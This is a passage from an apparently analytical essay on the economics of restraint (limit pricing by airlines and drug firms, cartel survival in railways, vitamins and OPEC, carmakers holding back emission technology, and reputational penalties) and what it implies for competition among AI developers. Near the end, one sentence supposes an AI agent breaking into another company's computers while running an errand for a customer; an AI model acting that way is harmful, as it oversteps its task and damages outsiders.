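U.S. Steel is the usual example. The company made about two-thirds of American steel when J. P. Morgan put it together in 1901. Its share had fallen to about half by 1911 and kept falling for decades. From 1901 to 1911 it lost about 3 per cent of its share each year, which is well within the range that the firm in Gaskins's model might choose.

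But U.S. Steel's falling share is poor evidence of patience, because it is consistent with several theories besides Gaskins's. A firm that ignored the future would charge the high price and lose share faster, and a firm with old mills and slow managers would lose share too. To tell these apart, we would need to know what U.S. Steel could have earned at other prices. The company also had a legal reason to go easy on its competitors, since the federal government sued to break it up in 1911 and didn't lose the case until 1920.

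### Airlines and the threat of Southwest

The evidence on airlines is much better, because we know when the threat began. Southwest Airlines, the most successful American low-cost carrier, expanded airport by airport. When it started flying from Washington Dulles in October 2006, it already served Cleveland but didn't yet fly between the two. United and Continental did, and they could guess that Southwest would start flying the route too.

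In *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2005, revised 2008) studied airline routes where Southwest operated at both ends but did not yet fly between them. Southwest had an 18.5 per cent chance of starting to fly such a route in any given quarter, about 70 times the chance on other routes. Goolsbee and Syverson found 704 of these threatened routes between 1993 and 2004, and compared the major airlines' fares with their fares two to three years before the threat.

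By the time Southwest was serving both airports on a route, fares were 17 per cent lower. Where it then waited three or more quarters to start flying between them, fares were 24 per cent lower. After it began flying the route, they were 29 per cent lower. More than half of Southwest's effect on fares therefore came before it flew the route.

The incumbents were responding to Southwest's threat to specific routes. If Southwest had simply picked airports that were becoming cheaper to operate from, the incumbents' fares should also have fallen on their other routes from those airports. Allowing for fare changes on those routes reduces the early cut only from 17 per cent to 15. The incumbents also didn't cut fares at neighbouring airports. For example, when Southwest threatened a route from Chicago Midway, fares on the equivalent route from O'Hare stayed about the same.

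These price cuts cost the airlines a lot of money. Gedge and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Steven Morrison that potential competition from Southwest on routes it did not yet fly saved passengers $3.3 billion in 1998. In Chicago Booth's *The Threat of Southwest Airlines*, Goolsbee called price cuts "tough medicine" because an airline that makes them earns far less.

Later data support the theory less well. In *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats*, Lawford (2025) repeated the analysis for 1999–2022. Fares fell by 6–8 per cent in the two quarters after the threat appeared, and by 16–18 per cent once Southwest arrived. If Southwest kept waiting, the early cut shrank to about 4 per cent. The early cuts are also no longer statistically significant once the calculation allows for correlation between quarters in an airline's fares on the same route. There were only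 78 threatened routes, and Southwest's arrival at two airports, Denver and Atlanta, accounted for nearly 60 per cent of them.

Lawford also objects that fares in the original study had already fallen by 13 per cent in the two years before Southwest was serving both airports, so part of the drop may have had another cause. Goolsbee and Syverson point out that Southwest announced new airports about six months ahead, and that industry insiders would have known sooner. This advance notice explains the later part of the decline better than the earlier part.

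Lawford does find that incumbents increased capacity by 10–40 per cent before Southwest entered, starting six quarters before the threat was established. Goolsbee and Syverson saw no clear change. Lawford concludes that airlines have switched from cutting fares to adding flights, which is a more convincing warning because it is harder to reverse. That may be right, but the objection about early fares also applies to capacity. If capacity was growing a year and a half before the threat was established, Southwest may have been attracted to routes that were already growing.

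So airlines probably gave up profit in advance, though the estimated amount depends a lot on the period and the method. Estimates from other studies in Lawford's survey range from no early fare cuts to cuts of 4–6 per cent.

### Deterrence or damage control?

An airline that cuts fares before Southwest enters may be trying to keep it away. It may equally expect Southwest to come anyway and want to secure its regular customers first, for example by getting them to build up frequent-flyer miles. In both cases the airline gives up profit now to earn more later, but the fare cut is limit pricing only if the aim is to deter entry.

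Goolsbee and Syverson looked at 223 routes that Southwest had announced in advance and started flying as soon as it arrived at the airport. The incumbents couldn't have deterred Southwest from entering these routes, and they made no significant fare cuts on them before it arrived. This suggests that they cut fares on other routes hoping to deter it, but the data are too limited to rule out that they behaved the same way on both kinds of route.

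Gedge and colleagues have a sharper test. A firm trying to deter entry should cut prices most when the chance of entry is intermediate, because sacrificing profit changes nothing when entry is very unlikely or nearly certain. A firm that has accepted entry and is preparing for it should cut prices more as entry becomes more likely.

They focused on 65 routes where one airline had been dominant, and estimated Southwest's chance of entering each within a year from factors such as distance and city size. Fares fell by 10–14 per cent on average when the threat of entry appeared, and they stayed low, as the model with drifting costs predicts. The pattern across routes fits deterrence well. On the fitted curve, the cut is deepest, at about 23 per cent of the average fare per mile, where Southwest had about a 40 per cent chance of entering. There is essentially no cut where the chance was close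 to zero or above about three-quarters.

Evidence from the same routes counts against several rival explanations. Before Southwest entered, its connecting flights carried less than 1.5 per cent of passengers, so the incumbents weren't reacting to existing competition. Capacity didn't change noticeably. Incumbents did sell more tickets jointly with other airlines, but mostly where Southwest was most likely to enter, which looks like preparing for its arrival. *A model of dynamic limit pricing* (Sweeting, Roberts and Gedge, 2020), the published version of this work, reports that its model can reproduce a similar pattern of price changes.

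This is the best evidence that a large company will give up money to influence what a competitor does later. But it comes from a small group of routes, which the researchers chose because they suited the theory. The theory depends on outsiders having trouble working out what a seat really costs, and they did on these routes because most of the incumbents' passengers were connecting through a hub.

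### Drug companies that advertised less

The test that Gedge and colleagues used comes from Ellison and Ellison (2011), who studied 63 drugs that lost their American patent protection between 1986 and 1992. In the group with the smallest sales, no drug faced a generic competitor within three years. In the next group, 43 per cent did, and in the three groups with the largest sales at least 80 per cent did. If the makers were trying to deter generics, they should have behaved differently in the second group than in the others, because deterrence might have worked there.

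They did, by advertising less, which Ellison and Ellison call "playing dead". Relative to sales, their representatives spent about a quarter as much time promoting these drugs to doctors as representatives for drugs in the groups on either side. A generic is chemically identical to the brand, and pharmacists often substitute it when a doctor has prescribed the brand. Advertising the brand therefore builds the market for the generic too, and advertising less makes that market smaller and less worth entering.

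The evidence is weak, by the paper's own account. The dip was significant in one statistical test but not in another. In the year before the patent ran out, only one of the nine drugs in the second group increased this kind of advertising relative to sales, but nine drugs are too few to prove much. Few of the paper's many tests found significant results.

Prices showed no significant pattern. Ellison and Ellison had already thought the textbook signalling story implausible here, because generic manufacturers can see the same prices and revenues as everybody else and so are hard to mislead.

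The drug study is still useful because it suggests how firms might try to deter rivals without expanding. The drug companies, if they were trying to deter rivals at all, did so by cutting back, whereas the airlines tried to deter a rival by expanding.

### When a firm can't afford to wait

The previous section showed how debt can make shareholders break a restraint. Supermarkets provide some evidence of how debt affects a firm that would otherwise invest in its future.

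A low price is partly an investment, because some of the customers it attracts will come back. Suppose a price cut costs a shop 100 this year and brings in an extra 120 next year. With a discount factor of 0.95, the return is worth 114 today, so the cut pays. If there's a one-in-five chance that the shop will go bankrupt first, the return is worth only about 91, and the shop should keep its prices up.

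Chevalier and Scharfstein (1996), in *Capital-Market Imperfections and Countercyclical Markups*, argue that in recessions, firms that are short of cash raise prices to increase this year's profit, even though they give up market share. Their argument is supported by evidence from the supermarket industry, where the chains under the most financial strain tended to raise prices relative to the others in downturns.

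Competitors seem to respond when a firm takes on heavy debt. Many American supermarket chains went through leveraged buyouts in the late 1980s, in which new owners buy a company largely with borrowed money. *Capital Structure and Product-Market Competition* (Chevalier 1995) found that other chains were more likely to enter or expand in places where a large share of the incumbents had taken on this debt. The announcement of a buyout also tended to raise the market value of the chain's local rivals, presumably because investors expected the chain to compete less hard.

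The evidence from airlines looks similar. Lawford's survey includes a 2019 study by Ma, in which incumbents with less debt cut fares more aggressively when Southwest threatened to enter a route. After Southwest entered, the more indebted airlines cut fares more. The survey also includes a 2018 study by Parise, in which airlines facing a greater threat from Southwest had more of their debt in long-term loans. Delaying repayment is a reasonable way to prepare for a long period of competition.

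Maksimovic's indebted firm and Chevalier and Scharfstein's both take money now at the expense of later, but they move their prices in opposite directions. In a cartel, Maksimovic's firm undercuts the others to grab one big profit. In a fight for customers, Chevalier and Scharfstein's firm charges the customers it already has a bit more. So you can't predict what a company will do just from knowing that it is patient. You also have to know which action will bring in more money later.

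### What a patient AI developer would do

The airline studies are evidence that some companies with shareholders can plan beyond the next quarter. Large airlines with ordinary investors appear to have cut fares by a tenth or more on routes where the competitor they feared wasn't yet flying.

These firms gave up immediate profit by selling more at lower prices. An AI developer that followed their example would release models sooner, charge less for them, give more away, and build data centres before it had the customers to fill them. This would sacrifice profit now for profit later without making a dangerous system less likely. A developer that loses money on its users for years to keep them is patient in this sense. So evidence that investors will tolerate long losses, which is sometimes offered in reply to the worry that they are impatient, doesn't show that they would tolerate a long delay.

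Signalling makes this worse. In the example from Milgrom and Roberts's model, the low price is convincing because a high-cost firm can't afford to copy it. A delay is not convincing in this way, because any developer can keep a model back, including one that has no model worth releasing. A leader that wants to discourage newcomers has to show what it can do, and if it waits quietly, it may look as if it has fallen behind. This problem is relevant to Google's response to ChatGPT, which a later section covers.

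Airlines gave up profit on routes where doing so might change what Southwest did, and mostly didn't where its arrival was close to certain. A developer that thinks its rivals will build a risky system whatever it does is like an airline on a route that Southwest has already announced. However patient it is, it has no strategic reason to give anything up. Gedge and colleagues add that deterrence should be weaker where several incumbents share a market, because each would like the others to give up the profit. There are several frontier developers, and all would gain if one discouraged the next entrant.

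Playing dead is the only strategy here that resembles caution. If a new product would show others that a market exists or that a technique works, its inventor has a selfish reason to keep quiet. A developer might therefore hold back a release or stop publishing research, which could keep a dangerous capability away from criminals for a while. But the developer would have no reason to stop using the system internally or building the next one, and outsiders would know less about both.

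Companies might also give up profit to head off regulation. Ellison and Ellison mention a 2006 study by Ellison and Wolfram of drug prices during the debate over President Clinton's health-care reform. Ellison and Wolfram treated pricing as a possible way to do this, and found that companies' price increases were related to how much they stood to lose from price controls. If the companies were holding prices down to prevent regulation, they were giving up profit by doing less of what alarmed the public, which is closer to what people hope for from AI developers than anything the airlines did. Their restraint would also have depended on their believing Congress was likely enough to act to justify the lost profit.

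## When have cartels held, and what broke them?

A cartel, unlike limit pricing, needs several firms to hold back at once. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cuts would undermine such agreements. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews the studies published since then on how cartels fared in practice.

Cartels last about five years on average, but many collapse within a year, many others last between five and ten, and a few last for decades. Producers of aluminium phosphide, a fumigant, started fixing prices in January 1990 and had given up by November because one large producer refused to go along. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before it first broke down.

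The average duration also depends on how researchers count, and ranges from 3.7 to 10 years across the samples in the survey. The lowest figure comes from a study that counts a cartel as new whenever an important member joins or leaves, and the highest comes from legal Japanese export cartels with government support.

A cartel's long life doesn't prove that it achieved much, because an agreement that requires almost nothing of its members is easy to keep. Some cartels meet for years with little effect on prices, and one study of legal Swedish cartels found that they hadn't raised prices at all.

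### What ends them

In four samples of international cartels, cheating and disagreement account for 24 to 59 per cent of the breakups. This gives Stigler's theory some support, but the category combines secret price cuts with open quarrels over market shares.

Levenstein and Suslow studied 50 cartel episodes in 19 industries and found that cheating had ended only three. New competitors ended just over a third, failed bargaining ended about a quarter, and wars and legal action ended roughly another quarter.

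These figures probably understate cheating, because historians tend to study cartels that left good records, and cartels that collapsed within months over cheating may have left none. Still, it makes sense that entry and bargaining matter so much. A high price attracts outsiders, and the longer it lasts, the more time they have to build factories. Costs and demand also change, so after a few years every member may be unhappy with the original division of the market.

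Cartels can get better at bargaining. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade without much success before forming a cartel in 1894 with better controls. They formed another in 1906 that lasted 50 years.

Successful cartels also work to make cheating visible or impossible. Some sell everything through a joint agency, so that no member sets its own price. American sugar refiners met every week and wrote new rules as members found new ways to cheat. When they caught a member cheating, they usually ignored the violation or matched it, a much milder response than the price wars in Green and Porter's model.

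The threat of retaliation helps hold cartels together. Dow, an American chemical company, had an agreement with German bromine producers that reserved some regions for them. Once the First World War stopped the Germans from exporting, they could no longer punish Dow, and it began selling in their regions.

The survey also suggests that growth helps firms hold back only when it is moderate. The economist George Symeonidis found that collusion was most likely in markets growing moderately, and less likely in those growing or shrinking fast. His explanation is that very rapid growth brings uncertainty and new competitors.

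### The cartels nobody caught

Most of what economists know about modern cartels comes from those that prosecutors caught, and this distorts averages such as how long cartels last. Suppose half of all cartels last one year and half last ten, so the true average is 5.5 years, and each year of operation has a 10 per cent chance of leaving evidence that prosecutors later find. Prosecutors will catch 10 per cent of the short cartels but about 65 per cent of the long ones, and the cartels they catch will have lasted 8.8 years on average.

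There are biases in the other direction too. The best-hidden cartels, which never enter the data, may last longest. Tougher enforcement also changes which cartels get caught, because the weakest may collapse right away, and those found in the next few years will then be unusually durable.

A 1918 law allowed American exporters to form cartels, which had less reason to hide than illegal ones. A typical export cartel lasted about five years. The five-year figure therefore probably doesn't just reflect which cartels prosecutors catch, though legal cartels are only a partial check.

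A bigger gap is that none of these samples include rivals who considered holding back together but never managed to start. The studies therefore provide some evidence about how long restraint lasts, but almost none about how often it begins.

### What made 81 cartels last longer or break up sooner

Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These lasted 8.1 years on average. For each year of a cartel's life, the researchers estimated the risk that it would break up, given that it had survived so far:

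**λ(*t*) = λ₀(*t*) × e^(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …)**

Here λ₀(*t*) is the underlying risk for any cartel of age *t*. Each *x* is a feature of the cartel or its surroundings, such as whether it has a scheme for compensating members, and each β measures how much that feature changes the risk. A β of 0.69 doubles the risk. For a cartel with a steady 10 per cent chance of breaking up each year, that cuts its expected life from ten years to five.

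Nearly 80 per cent of the cartels ended when the authorities intervened, so a single estimate of the risk of a cartel ending would mostly reflect prosecution. Levenstein and Suslow therefore estimated the risk of prosecution separately from the risk of "natural death", which includes new competitors entering the market, members cheating, and a member deciding to report the others in exchange for amnesty.

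Reporting a cartel in return for amnesty can be a business decision. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over vitamins, told the authorities about a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive. That cartel no longer had much effect on prices because Monsanto, a growing producer, had refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc didn't report its methylglucamine cartel, whose two members controlled the whole world market.

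**Patience.** Changes in market interest rates had no significant effect on a cartel's chance of natural death. But a cartel was significantly more likely to die if a member earned too little to cover its interest payments. A cartel's patience seems to depend on its most desperate member, and the average cost of borrowing is a poor measure of that member's finances.

Levenstein and Suslow took this measure of distress from the economist Meghan Busse. In a 2002 study of price wars among American airlines, she found that airlines in worse financial condition were more likely to start them. An airline that's short of cash can raise some quickly by cutting fares and filling seats, and its rivals can't do much to punish a company that may not exist next year. They may even prefer to push it out of business. Supermarkets that were short of cash tended to raise prices instead, as the previous section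 described. This may be because shoppers are slow to leave a supermarket, while a fare cut brings in passengers right away.

About a third of the cartels had agreed in advance what to do when a member sold more than its share. In the citric acid cartel, a company that oversold one year had to buy citric acid the next year from a member that had sold less than its share. Cartels with such schemes were significantly less likely to collapse on their own. The schemes removed much of the gain from overselling, and nobody had to prove whether the cause was cheating or luck.

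Nearly every cartel could threaten retaliation, but only 19 per cent carried it out, and those were significantly more likely to break up on their own. Retaliation may not have caused the breakups, because Levenstein and Suslow think that cartels which punish often have a deeper disagreement about prices or market shares.

Levenstein and Suslow recorded whether a cartel had ever used compensation or punishment, but not when. Longer-lasting cartels had more time to try either, which would tend to make both look linked to longer life. This bias may exaggerate the benefit of compensation, but it makes the result for punishment more convincing, because punishment was linked to shorter life despite this bias.

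**Organisation and size.** Cartels that relied on a trade association were less likely to collapse but more likely to be prosecuted, presumably because associations keep records. The number of members had no significant effect on either risk. In theory, each extra firm makes restraint harder, and this result is only weak evidence against that, because the sample leaves out groups too large to form a cartel at all. Most of these industries were also highly concentrated, with the four largest firms holding about three-quarters of the market on average.

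### The railways that kept falling out

In the 1880s, the few American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast belonged to a legal cartel, the Joint Executive Committee. It set an official rate, which averaged about 25 cents per 100 pounds, and gave each railway a share of the traffic.

Carrying one more wagon of grain cost a railway very little, so it could profit by secretly offering a shipper a discount. The shipping figures the committee collected each week showed a railway when it was losing traffic, but not whether a rival's discount was the reason.

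*A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) tested whether the railways had switched between cooperation and competition, using weekly data from January 1880 to April 1886. The table compares Porter's estimates with press reports from the time, using figures from *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013).

| Year | Weeks of cooperation, according to the press | Weeks of cooperation, by Porter's estimate |
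|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 52 | 52 |
| 1881 | 15 | 26 |
| 1882 | 48 | 41 |
| 1883 | 47 | 52 |
| 1884 | 22 | 33 |
| 1885 | 12 | 26 |
| 1886 (16 weeks) | 7 | 16 |
| Total (328 weeks) | 203 | 246 |

The railway cartel held between 62 and 75 per cent of the time. Economists disagree about exactly when the railways were cooperating, even with weekly figures.

Ellison (1994) used the same cartel to test Green and Porter's theory that unexpectedly weak demand sets off price wars and Rotemberg and Saloner's theory that booms do. He found some support for Green and Porter's theory, but little evidence that the railways started price wars when one of them had a suspiciously large share of the traffic, which is odd if they were watching for cheating.

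Mariuzzo and Walsh also trace the wars to surprises, in their case unexpected changes in the price of grain in New York. The railways coped better with changes they could foresee. When the ice melted on the Great Lakes each spring, shippers could again send grain by lake and canal. This route took about three weeks, compared with three days by rail, but cost only about 15 cents per 100 pounds. Mariuzzo and Walsh find that the cartel adjusted its prices to this yearly cycle.

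Even a predictable drop in demand can limit restraint, though. *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, by Lobato and Walsh, models a cartel that expects a large and lasting fall in demand. In their model, members can't sustain the highest joint profit even before the fall, because they have less future profit to lose.

New competition probably hurt the cartel too. The Chicago and Atlantic Railway entered in mid-1883, and the number of peaceful weeks in press reports fell from 47 in 1883 to 22 in 1884 and 12 in 1885. The timing fits Levenstein and Suslow's emphasis on entry, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

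Debt may also cause cartels to break down. *The JEC Revisited* compares the railways, which had borrowed heavily, with the express companies, which were all creditors and whose cartel had no breakdowns in the same period. A comparison of two cartels can't prove much, but it agrees with the evidence on distressed firms.

Whether the railways' cartel succeeded depends on how one interprets the price wars. In Green and Porter's theory, the wars sustained the cartel. The economist Paul MacAvoy thought the cartel had failed because the railways couldn't stop one another from cheating. In 1887, Congress created a commission to regulate the railways and prohibited them from pooling their traffic or earnings.

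### Vitamins

The vitamin cartels of the 1990s come closest to a controlled experiment, because much the same companies ran several cartels at once and only some of the cartels collapsed. The Swiss drug company Roche worked with 20 other producers to fix prices in 16 product categories. Six of these cartels fell apart in 1994 or 1995. The other ten lasted until American prosecutors closed in on them in 1999.

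In the summer of 1989, the producers of vitamins A and E froze their market shares at the previous year's levels. Each autumn, executives forecast total demand for the coming year and converted each company's share into tonnes. A vitamin A producer that ended the year well over its quota had to buy from the others.

Igami and Sugaya (2021), in *Measuring the Incentive to Collude*, used court records to calculate how tempting it was for cartel members to cheat. For vitamin C, they treated the main cartel, the year after it broke up, and a suspected earlier cartel in the 1980s as periods of collusion. Over those periods, the price averaged $13.61 a kilo and Roche's cost averaged about $6.30, so each extra kilo Roche sold at that price would have earned it more than $7 in profit.

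Managers in the vitamin cartels met every three months and compared each company's reported sales with government trade statistics. This worked because each company made a given vitamin at only one or two plants, usually in its home country. For example, only one member of the vitamin B2 cartel produced in Japan, so the others could check its reported sales against Japanese export figures.

Igami and Sugaya modelled a company that could cheat for three months before the others found out and returned to ordinary competition for good. With a yearly discount factor of 0.8, that threat was enough to deter cheating in the cartels that survived. In their model, the vitamin C cartel couldn't have held if cheating had taken a year to detect, and cutting the delay to one month would have helped only slightly.

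The vitamin C cartel began in January 1991 with four members and raised the price by more than 30 per cent. Chinese researchers had developed a cheaper way to make the vitamin, and by 1995 more than 20 Chinese firms had entered the market. The cartel kept underestimating them. It set its quotas for 1995 assuming that Chinese output would stop growing, and broke up that August.

Roche had the lowest costs and had led the cartels from the start, but by 1995 it had the strongest reason to leave. Chinese producers were taking more of the market and demand was weakening, which left less for the cartel to divide. The agreement fixed Roche's share of what remained, and Roche could have won a larger share in open competition. In Igami and Sugaya's model, the cartel would have survived if its members' costs had been equal.

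A different division of the market might have kept Roche in, but the largest members resisted renegotiating because they feared the talks would never end. Limit pricing wouldn't have worked either, because by Igami and Sugaya's calculation, a price low enough to hold back the Chinese producers would have left the cartel with little reason to exist.

In the main version of the model, neither Chinese competition nor weaker demand would have ended the cartel without the other. That conclusion is fragile, since other assumptions about the Chinese producers give them a larger role. The result also depends on the discount factor. With a lower one, the model implies that the cartel should have been unstable almost from the beginning, and with a high enough one, that it should have survived. The comparison between vitamins is more persuasive, because with the same discount factor of 0.8 the model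 correctly implies that the cartels in vitamins A and E and in beta carotene would last.

Those cartels ended when Rhône-Poulenc applied for amnesty in January 1999. Roche and BASF, a German chemical company, agreed to pay $725 million in American fines, and the European Union fined the companies more than €855 million, according to *Collusion Course* (Blumberg, 2022). Sugaya suggested to Blumberg that a large customer might also disrupt a cartel by suddenly buying everything from one company, because the others might think that company was cheating.

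### Oil

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, or OPEC, is the most famous cartel, but it is a poor guide to how companies behave. Levenstein and Suslow leave it out of their survey because governments also want political influence and economic stability, and have other ways of enforcing agreements. Like companies in a cartel, though, OPEC's members are tempted to produce more than they agreed to, because many of them can pump an extra barrel for a small fraction of its price.

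OPEC was founded in 1960 but began setting output quotas only in 1982. Several members exceeded theirs, while high prices encouraged production outside the cartel, such as in the North Sea. Saudi Arabia offset the extra oil by pumping less, and its output fell from nearly 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to under 3 million in the summer of 1985. It then gave up the cuts and raised production, and by the middle of 1986 the price had fallen from almost $30 a barrel to around $10.

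OPEC members have a reason to understate their output, so the cartel relies on outside estimates. These make violations easier to detect than to stop. Saudi Arabia has enough spare capacity to punish other members by flooding the market, but doing so costs it money too.

OPEC brought in Russia and other producers in late 2016, after the growth of American shale oil helped push prices down. In March 2020, Russia refused to cut output further as the pandemic reduced demand, and Saudi Arabia responded by increasing its own. After a price war of about five weeks, the producers agreed to cut 9.7 million barrels a day, almost a tenth of world supply. They also required countries that exceeded their quotas to make up for it with extra cuts later, much as the vitamin producers had done.

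This didn't end the quarrels. Angola left OPEC at the start of 2024 after a dispute over its quota. In 2025, eight members of the wider group raised output faster than planned, which many analysts saw partly as punishment for Kazakhstan and Iraq, which had repeatedly exceeded their quotas. The eight then agreed to pause further increases for the first three months of 2026. OPEC has lasted for more than 60 years, but its members have limited their output much less consistently.

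### Agreeing to hold back a technology

All these cartels restricted sales of existing products. AI developers would need something closer to an agreement to hold back a technology. Ivaldi and colleagues thought such agreements very unlikely, because rivals can't easily see what is happening in each other's laboratories. Carmakers have nevertheless held back a technology by agreement at least once, and perhaps twice.

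In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing equipment to reduce air pollution. The carmakers had agreed to share patents without charging each other, so each had little to gain from inventing something first. According to the government, they had also agreed to install new devices only at the same time. A company could hardly break that agreement secretly, since anyone could inspect its cars.

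Outsiders disrupted the arrangement. The carmakers had told California they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964, the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which meant new cars would need controls a year earlier. The carmakers then found they could fit their own to the 1966 models. They settled the case in 1969 without admitting guilt, so no court ruled on the government's account.

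The second case is better established, because the companies admitted taking part. In July 2021, the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded on cleaning diesel exhaust between 2009 and 2014. Their cars injected a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down harmful nitrogen oxides. Cleaner exhaust requires more fluid, and so a bigger tank or more frequent refills. At regular technical meetings, the companies agreed on tank sizes and assured each other that none of their cars would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

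So rivals can slow a technology together for years. But in both cases they held back something that protected the public, which probably made the agreement easier to keep. Cleaner exhaust mostly benefits people other than the driver, so a carmaker that broke the agreement would have had higher costs and few extra sales. It would also have shown regulators how clean exhaust could be. An agreement to slow AI capabilities would be harder to keep, because it would hold back something that customers want to buy.

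### Conditions that favoured survival

In these studies and cases, restraint tended to last longer when:

- outsiders couldn't easily enter the market or expand
- members could check each other's conduct within a few months, using information that none of them controlled
- a member that exceeded its share could compensate the others without a price war
- no member was close to bankruptcy
- members had similar costs, so that the original division of the market continued to suit them
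- changes in demand were small or predictable
- a member that broke ranks would have gained little

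## Do reputation and liability make firms careful?

Cartel members have to punish each other for breaking ranks. Even when rivals have no agreement, customers can punish a careless company by leaving, and victims can punish it by suing. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep a company honest.

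They assume harsh conditions in which no court enforces promises, managers place no value on honesty, and customers can't judge quality until they have bought the product. But customers talk to each other, so a company that cheats one customer loses all of them from then on.

Even so, the threat of losing customers can fail to keep a company careful. Suppose a careful version of a product costs 60 to make and a careless version costs 40. If competition pushes the price down to 60, a company selling the careful version makes no profit, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. It would do better to sell the careless version for 60, keep the extra 20 and close down. Customers expect this, so they refuse to pay more than 40, and nobody makes the careful version.

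The price therefore has to be high enough for honesty to earn a profit. Call the profit per unit *m*. An honest company earns *m* in every period, which is worth *m* / (1 − δ) today, where δ is the discount factor. A cheat earns *m* + 20 once. If the company sells the same number of units either way, honesty is at least as good when

***m* ≥ 20 × (1 − δ) / δ**

If customers find out within a year and the yearly discount factor is 0.95, *m* has to be just over 1, so a price of 62 is enough. If they take ten years, δ¹⁰ replaces δ, and *m* has to be about 13. Reputation is therefore a cheap safeguard against faults that show up quickly, such as a chatbot getting sums wrong, but an expensive one against faults that take a decade to appear, as with a model that might one day help someone make a biological weapon.

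A rival can't win customers by undercutting the price of 62, because customers know that a company earning too little profit has no reason to stay honest. In Klein and Leffler's model, rivals compete instead by spending money on things that would be worthless if customers stopped trusting them, such as advertising or a carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending works like collateral. AI developers spend heavily on computing, but their brands are better collateral than their chips, because other companies could use the chips but not the brands.

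### When the victims are strangers

In this model, the people harmed by carelessness also decide whether to buy again. But people downstream of a polluting factory may never have bought anything from it, and its customers still get what they paid for.

Economists have used share prices to test whether reputation matters. In an event study, they estimate how a company's shares would have moved on a given day if they had followed the market as usual, and attribute the rest of the movement to that day's news. If a share normally moves in line with the market but falls 3 per cent on a day when the market falls 1 per cent, the abnormal return is −2 per cent. Economists then subtract fines and compensation from the abnormal loss in the company's market value to estimate how much investors expect the damage to its reputation to cost.

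Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied American companies that broke environmental rules. According to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the paper, they collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and had penalty figures for 148 of them. The companies' share values fell by an average of 1.69 per cent when the first news was of an allegation and 1.58 per cent when it was of a formal charge.

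Legal costs can account for those losses. In the cases with data on penalties, these costs averaged 2.26 per cent of the company's market value, while its shares lost only 0.62 per cent. When cases that first reached the press at settlement are excluded, legal costs left about a fifth of the loss to be explained by reputation, an amount statistically indistinguishable from zero. Bigger fines went with bigger losses, but the type of harm made no clear difference to their size.

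Fraud is very different. Its victims are people the company trades with, and Mirova cites earlier work by the same researchers in which lost reputation accounted for more than 90 per cent of companies' losses from committing fraud.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the environmental result and then repeated the analysis with newer cases. Share prices fell by less in the newer cases than in the original ones, and the reputational penalty was still insignificant on average. Wehrly also worked on the original study, so the replication isn't fully independent.

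American cases are hard to study because investors may hear about an investigation, then charges, then a fine and then private lawsuits, over several years. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided this problem by using British cases from 2001 to January 2011, when financial regulators normally announced nothing until they had finished an investigation and set the penalty, and private lawsuits by investors were practically unknown.

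They started with 341 announcements, 83 of which concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They removed cases where the news had leaked, the amount of compensation was unclear or something else had happened to the company, which left 40. In 26 of these, the company had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable financial products. In the other 14, it had harmed outsiders, for example by failing to guard against money laundering or by manipulating the market. The table shows average changes over the three days around the announcement, as a percentage of the company's value.

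| | All 40 cases | Customers or investors harmed | Outsiders harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share value | −1.68 | −2.62 | +0.24 |
| Fines and compensation | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Change left over for reputation | −1.41 | −2.31 | +0.43 |

Companies that harmed their customers or investors lost far more in reputation than they paid in penalties. Companies that harmed outsiders lost nothing measurable. (The small rise isn't statistically significant, and Armour and colleagues suggest that investors may have been relieved that the regulator hadn't found something worse.)

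Regulators evidently didn't treat the outsiders' cases as milder, since fines in them averaged 0.19 per cent of the company's value, compared with 0.13 per cent in the others. Still, 14 cases is a small number, and a lapse in money-laundering checks is very different from an accident that kills people. Armour and colleagues also found that larger companies lost a smaller share of their value, which is discouraging if reputation is supposed to discipline some of the largest companies in the world.

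In a later VoxEU column, the three researchers concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are outsiders, because the market won't.

For AI, this suggests that reputation should work reasonably well against harm to users and badly against harm to everyone else. A law firm will look for another AI system if the one it uses invents court cases, but it has no complaint about the product if criminals use the same system to attack a hospital.

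Some faults that hurt strangers also alarm customers. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers while doing an errand for a customer, that customer may wonder what it will do to theirs. Employees also deal with the company, so researchers who care about strangers can punish it for harming them, which is how Amodei's "race to the top" is supposed to work. But the polluters and the banks also had employees with consciences, and whatever those employees did had no visible effect on the share price.

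### What a new competitor did to credit ratings

Klein and Leffler's argument also implies that competition can make companies less careful. A reputation is worth protecting because it brings future profit, and new competitors reduce that profit.

Credit rating agencies are a good place to look for this effect. An agency grades how likely a company is to repay its bonds. Investors use the grades for free, while the companies that issue the bonds pay for them and prefer high grades. Concern for its reputation should stop an agency from selling high grades, because nobody would pay for them once investors stopped believing them. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business for decades, but then a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded quickly. Its share of bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

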